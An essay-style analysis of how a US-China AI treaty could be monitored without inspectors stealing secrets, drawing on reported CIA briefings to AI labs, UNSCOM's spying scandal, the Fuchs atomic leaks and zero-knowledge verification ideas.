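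Since 2016, trade secret law has given whistleblowers immunity for revealing a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity wouldn't cover a report to a Chinese treaty inspector, and it might not cover a report about research that is dangerous but legal.

### Why secret evidence is hard to use

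An agency that has collected good evidence may still be unable to show it to anyone. If it publishes an intercepted message, the senders will stop using that channel. If it reveals a fact that only six employees knew, their employer can narrow its search for the source to those six. The loss is greater the longer the agency expects to need the source.

A missile dispute shows how this can affect treaty enforcement. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it didn't publicly identify the missile until late 2017. In November 2018 the American intelligence chief, Dan Coats, explained that Russia had disguised the programme by testing the missile from a fixed launcher at long range and from a mobile one at short range. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in breach a few days later. Russia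 consistently denied the violation, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

The allies took more than four years to agree publicly on an accusation that now looks well founded, which would be far too slow for AI. The Chinese government could also answer an American accusation by citing Iraq or the lack of public evidence in the September advisory on distillation.

Governments sometimes publicize intelligence despite the drawbacks. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States released unusually detailed intelligence about Russia's plans. Many people doubted the warnings, but the invasion confirmed them within weeks. A warning about a secret AI project might be harder to confirm publicly, because the developer could use the model only inside its own laboratory, or cancel the project and deny it had existed.

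Courts need evidence that the other side can challenge. In an American criminal trial, prosecutors can sometimes replace a secret document with a summary. But if a fair trial requires the original and the agency won't release it, they may have to drop the charges. Economic sanctions are easier to impose because an American judge can review the classified evidence without showing it to the company. European courts are stricter. In the *Kadi* case, the EU's highest court ruled in 2013 against sanctions on a Saudi businessman because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the accusations against him.

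An agency can avoid part of the problem by using secret information only to choose where inspectors should look. If the inspectors find forbidden work, they can publish their own photographs and measurements without revealing the original source. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could also make non-cooperation, such as refusing to let inspectors in, a violation in itself, which other states could verify without seeing any intelligence. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would have to change for this to work against its most powerful members, because it lets the United States and China each block an inspection in the Executive Council. Such a veto would be lawful, and the accuser would be left with evidence it can't show.

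## Whether monitoring can be kept apart from stealing secrets

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA shares some top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI with leading American AI companies to help them stay ahead of China. The CIA is also one of the agencies that would look for dangerous Chinese projects. If it passes what it learns to those projects' competitors, China has good reason to treat American monitoring as industrial espionage. Auditors and inspectors could also take secrets, because anyone who understands a method well enough to judge it dangerous may be able to copy it.

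### What the CIA tells American companies

*China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Post's report, which drew on one current and two former American officials. The officials said that a new CIA unit tells American AI companies where China's AI work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. Two of them named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as participants, but the Post couldn't confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The current official said that Congress knows about the arrangement.

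The missing detail matters a great deal. American agencies regularly warn companies about hackers, and nobody would object much to a warning that Chinese spies want a company's chip designs. News that a Chinese laboratory is stuck on a line of research is more valuable, since it could save an American competitor months of work even though it contains no stolen code. Giving a company a description of a Chinese training method would plainly be industrial espionage.

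For decades, the CIA avoided giving stolen secrets to companies. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), presidents and agency heads thought that spies should protect the country and not individual businesses, and that giving secrets to chosen firms would distort the American market. President Obama put the rule in writing in 2014, and President Biden repeated it in 2022. The CIA declined to say how its briefings to the AI companies fit Biden's order.

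The rule may restrict only why agencies collect trade secrets. An agency could collect a Chinese company's plans in order to judge a military threat, then share its analysis with American companies. I think that would follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

There were always exceptions. During the Cold War, the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But those contractors were building weapons for the government, whereas AI companies sell the same models to the armed forces and to everyone else. American officials also complain that China has for years given its own firms stolen American technology, such as F-35 fighter data and genetically modified corn seeds.

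Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that American intelligence agencies had misrepresented competition as a security issue and stolen other countries' trade secrets, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) paraphrased her as saying that the agencies were blurring the boundary between security and competition. That is a fair description of the problem, but the Post's report doesn't show that the CIA stole anything from a Chinese company. Some of the analysis could have come from published papers. In the remarks the two outlets reported, Mao didn't address American accusations of Chinese theft, including September's advisory on distillation.

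### The 2015 pledge

The US and Chinese governments once agreed, at least on paper, where the boundary lay. In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Chen and Lim, 2015, *Xi Jinping’s Economic Cybersecurity Agreement with Barack Obama*). The agreement also set up a hotline and two working groups.

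The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* says China appeared to accept, for the first time, the American distinction between hacking for national security and hacking for profit. The United States had charged members of the Chinese military with economic espionage the year before, and Obama had threatened further action just before the summit. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore asked whether the pledge was a real breakthrough or a tactic to avoid sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) saw the pledge as the foundation of an international norm.

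The pledge had mixed results. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits.

The pledge would be even harder to apply to AI because it depends on intent. The hackers in the American indictment had taken information about a solar panel maker's costs, which has no obvious military use, so their motive was fairly easy to guess. But a frontier model can be used both to write advertisements and to break into power stations, so a government that stole its training code could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was worried about such attacks. The pledge also covers only theft by computer, so it doesn't apply to secrets passed on by a recruited engineer or memorized by an inspector.

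### What the two governments are discussing now

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials supported the talks partly for the insight Washington would gain into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument makes sense in Washington, but Chinese officials who read it might decide to say as little as possible in the talks.

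The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count.

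Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. It isn't clear whether officials held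 a separate round of talks in November. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these published commitments lets either country inspect anything. Even exchanging testing methods could give away secrets. For example, a list of test questions about viruses shows what the testers think a model might be able to do.

### How American spying damaged the inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it relied on governments for help. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and governments lent it many of its inspectors and paid their salaries.

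Iraqi security units moved documents and equipment out of sites before inspectors arrived. In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to those units' radio traffic, with help from American and other intelligence agencies. This was within its mandate, since it needed to find what Iraq was hiding. But in March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's leaders hadn't known. Most of the intercepts had little to do with banned weapons, but they could have helped in planning airstrikes on Iraq.

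The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, hours after UNSCOM withdrew its staff. The targets included some of the security organisations the inspectors had investigated.

The spying scandal made it much harder for UNSCOM's inspectors to return to Iraq. They had already left when newspapers broke the story in January 1999, and Iraq had stopped cooperating months earlier. For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and UNSCOM's supporters had dismissed this as an excuse. Now that the accusation had proved partly true, Russia and other critics on the Security Council could use it against UNSCOM.

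The council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN and were paid by it. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, came out of retirement to run it. He said he would accept tips from governments but wouldn't give them inspection results in return. His inspectors didn't enter Iraq until November 2002. In the meantime, British and American agencies had to rely much more on the human sources who misled them about Iraq's weapons.

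Most of UNSCOM's inspectors had probably done nothing wrong. The government that supplied the equipment was the dishonest party, and background checks on the inspectors would not have revealed what the equipment contained.

### What atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, also had permission to be where he was. He joined the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, with the British team after British security officers cleared him. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

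A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that Fuchs and other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet bomb, estimates that they saved it one or two years. Others think it could have been less, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and a better design couldn't help it mine faster. Soviet physicists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and considerably more powerful than their copy of the American one.

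People still disagree about whether the leak made the world safer. Theodore Hall, another physicist who passed secrets from the project, said in old age that he had feared an American monopoly. He reasoned that two nuclear powers would restrain each other, and some people credit the Soviet bomb with discouraging the United States from using nuclear weapons again. Those who disagree point out that in January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and that in the spring Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. Some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin bolder. Fuchs's arrest also helped wreck talks on restoring nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States.

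Both arguments probably overstate how much the spies mattered. If Holloway is right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb by 1951 without them, so espionage can explain the timing of the rivalry but not most of its course.

A leak could matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union took four years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb because it had to build reactors and factories. A developer that already has chips could try a stolen training method the same week, and could use stolen weights without any training. But AI researchers often rediscover each other's ideas quickly, so many stolen secrets would soon lose their value.

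### How much a monitor has to see

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare largely because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal enough to help a rival attack. In AI, the rival might also copy what it sees, and how much it could copy depends on what the monitors are trying to find out.

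| What monitors want to know | What they need to examine | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an undeclared data centre? | Heat, power use and deliveries | Its location, and almost nothing about the models |
| How large was a training run? | Chip counts and job logs | The developer's plans and timetable |
| Can a model help someone make a weapon? | The model's answers, with its safeguards off | Dangerous instructions, or answers for training a rival model |
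| Is AI speeding up research? | Internal test scores, records and interviews | Ways to organise faster research |
| Does a new training method break a ban? | Source code and experiments | The method itself |

Compute controls mostly involve the first two questions. Auditing and espionage are most useful for the other three, where the danger of theft is greatest.

A private auditor is easier to deter than a foreign inspector. If someone from METR sold Anthropic's methods to a competitor, Anthropic could sue and prosecutors could bring charges, whereas a foreign inspector who stole the same methods would go home and might be promoted for it.

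### Which remedies would stop a thief

Using inspectors from several countries makes a false report less likely, because a Brazilian or Kenyan inspector has little reason to support an American or Chinese lie. But a mixed team doesn't protect secrets, since each additional government might want them too. UNSCOM's inspectors came from dozens of countries, and American intelligence still used their equipment to spy.

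Limiting an inspection to narrow, agreed questions protects mainly against carelessness. An honest inspector who has come to count chips won't copy the source code, so she can't leak it by accident. To stop a dishonest inspector, the host must also limit what she can physically reach. Managed access does this by covering unrelated material, but if the question is whether a particular method is legal, the host has to let the inspector see that method.

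Tools that reveal only whether a developer has complied offer much better protection against a dishonest inspector, because she never sees the secret. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar equipment that could measure plutonium inside a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The aim was to confirm that the container held weapons material without revealing the weapon's design. They demonstrated prototypes, but the countries never put the system into regular use.

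Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and an inspector who can choose her own questions can combine the answers. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). That might be enough to work out several important settings in a training run, but it is far too little to steal the model. A terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to extract at one answer a second. To protect the training settings, both sides should fix the questions in advance and limit how many times inspectors can ask them.

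Both sides also have to trust the machine. After UNSCOM, a host would be foolish to accept a sealed box from a foreign government without checking it for a transmitter, and the inspectors have as much reason to distrust a box the host built. One solution is for the two sides to build many copies together. Each side picks some at random to take apart, and the inspectors use one of the rest. This makes cheating risky for both, though a cleverly hidden flaw in the shared design could still fool one of them.

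Rules separating monitoring staff from industry might forbid inspectors to own shares in AI companies or work for one within two years of an inspection. Such rules would help keep an honest inspector from accidentally revealing secrets in a new job, but they would do little to stop someone who secretly sends files to a company.

Governments would also need to separate the officials who check foreign projects from those who brief companies at home. Congress could investigate whether the United States was keeping them apart, but China couldn't, and the CIA's briefings will make China less likely to trust anyone's assurances. Blix's rule is stronger because intelligence agencies send tips to the inspectors and get no secrets back. The draft treaty on superintelligence would instead give the United States and China everything the treaty body received.

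### What would show whether rivals could accept this

Governments could test the protections by hiring people to break them. They could set up a mock AI laboratory containing a planted violation and a harmless secret, such as an unusual training setting. Skilled AI researchers would play dishonest inspectors, carrying out a real inspection while trying to steal the secret. The organisers would have to measure both whether the secret was kept and whether the violation was found, because a system that missed the violation would be useless for monitoring even if it kept the secret.

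Researchers should also find out how long AI secrets stay valuable. They could measure how long competitors took to discover past methods independently. If it usually took three months, inspectors could examine most training methods after a four-month delay and give away very little. But they would also learn about dangerous methods four months late, which might be too late if AI was improving quickly. If secrets usually lasted for years, developers would have much stronger reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from their code.

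The United States could publish rules on what the CIA may tell companies and allow an independent official to report on whether the agency follows them. Rules that allowed warnings about spies but no technical details would make China's complaint less convincing, at least to other countries. China could make a matching promise about its own agencies and companies. Neither country could fully check the other's promise, but a defector or a leaked document might expose a lie, as reporters exposed the American operation in Iraq.

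The two governments could then try a joint inspection on a model whose weights and training methods are already public. Neither would risk losing an AI secret, so if one refused, that would suggest it objected to inspection itself and not only to theft. If the trial worked, they could repeat it on a model that one had kept secret for a year, and then on a newer one. Where a government refused to continue would show how much secrecy it was willing to give up.
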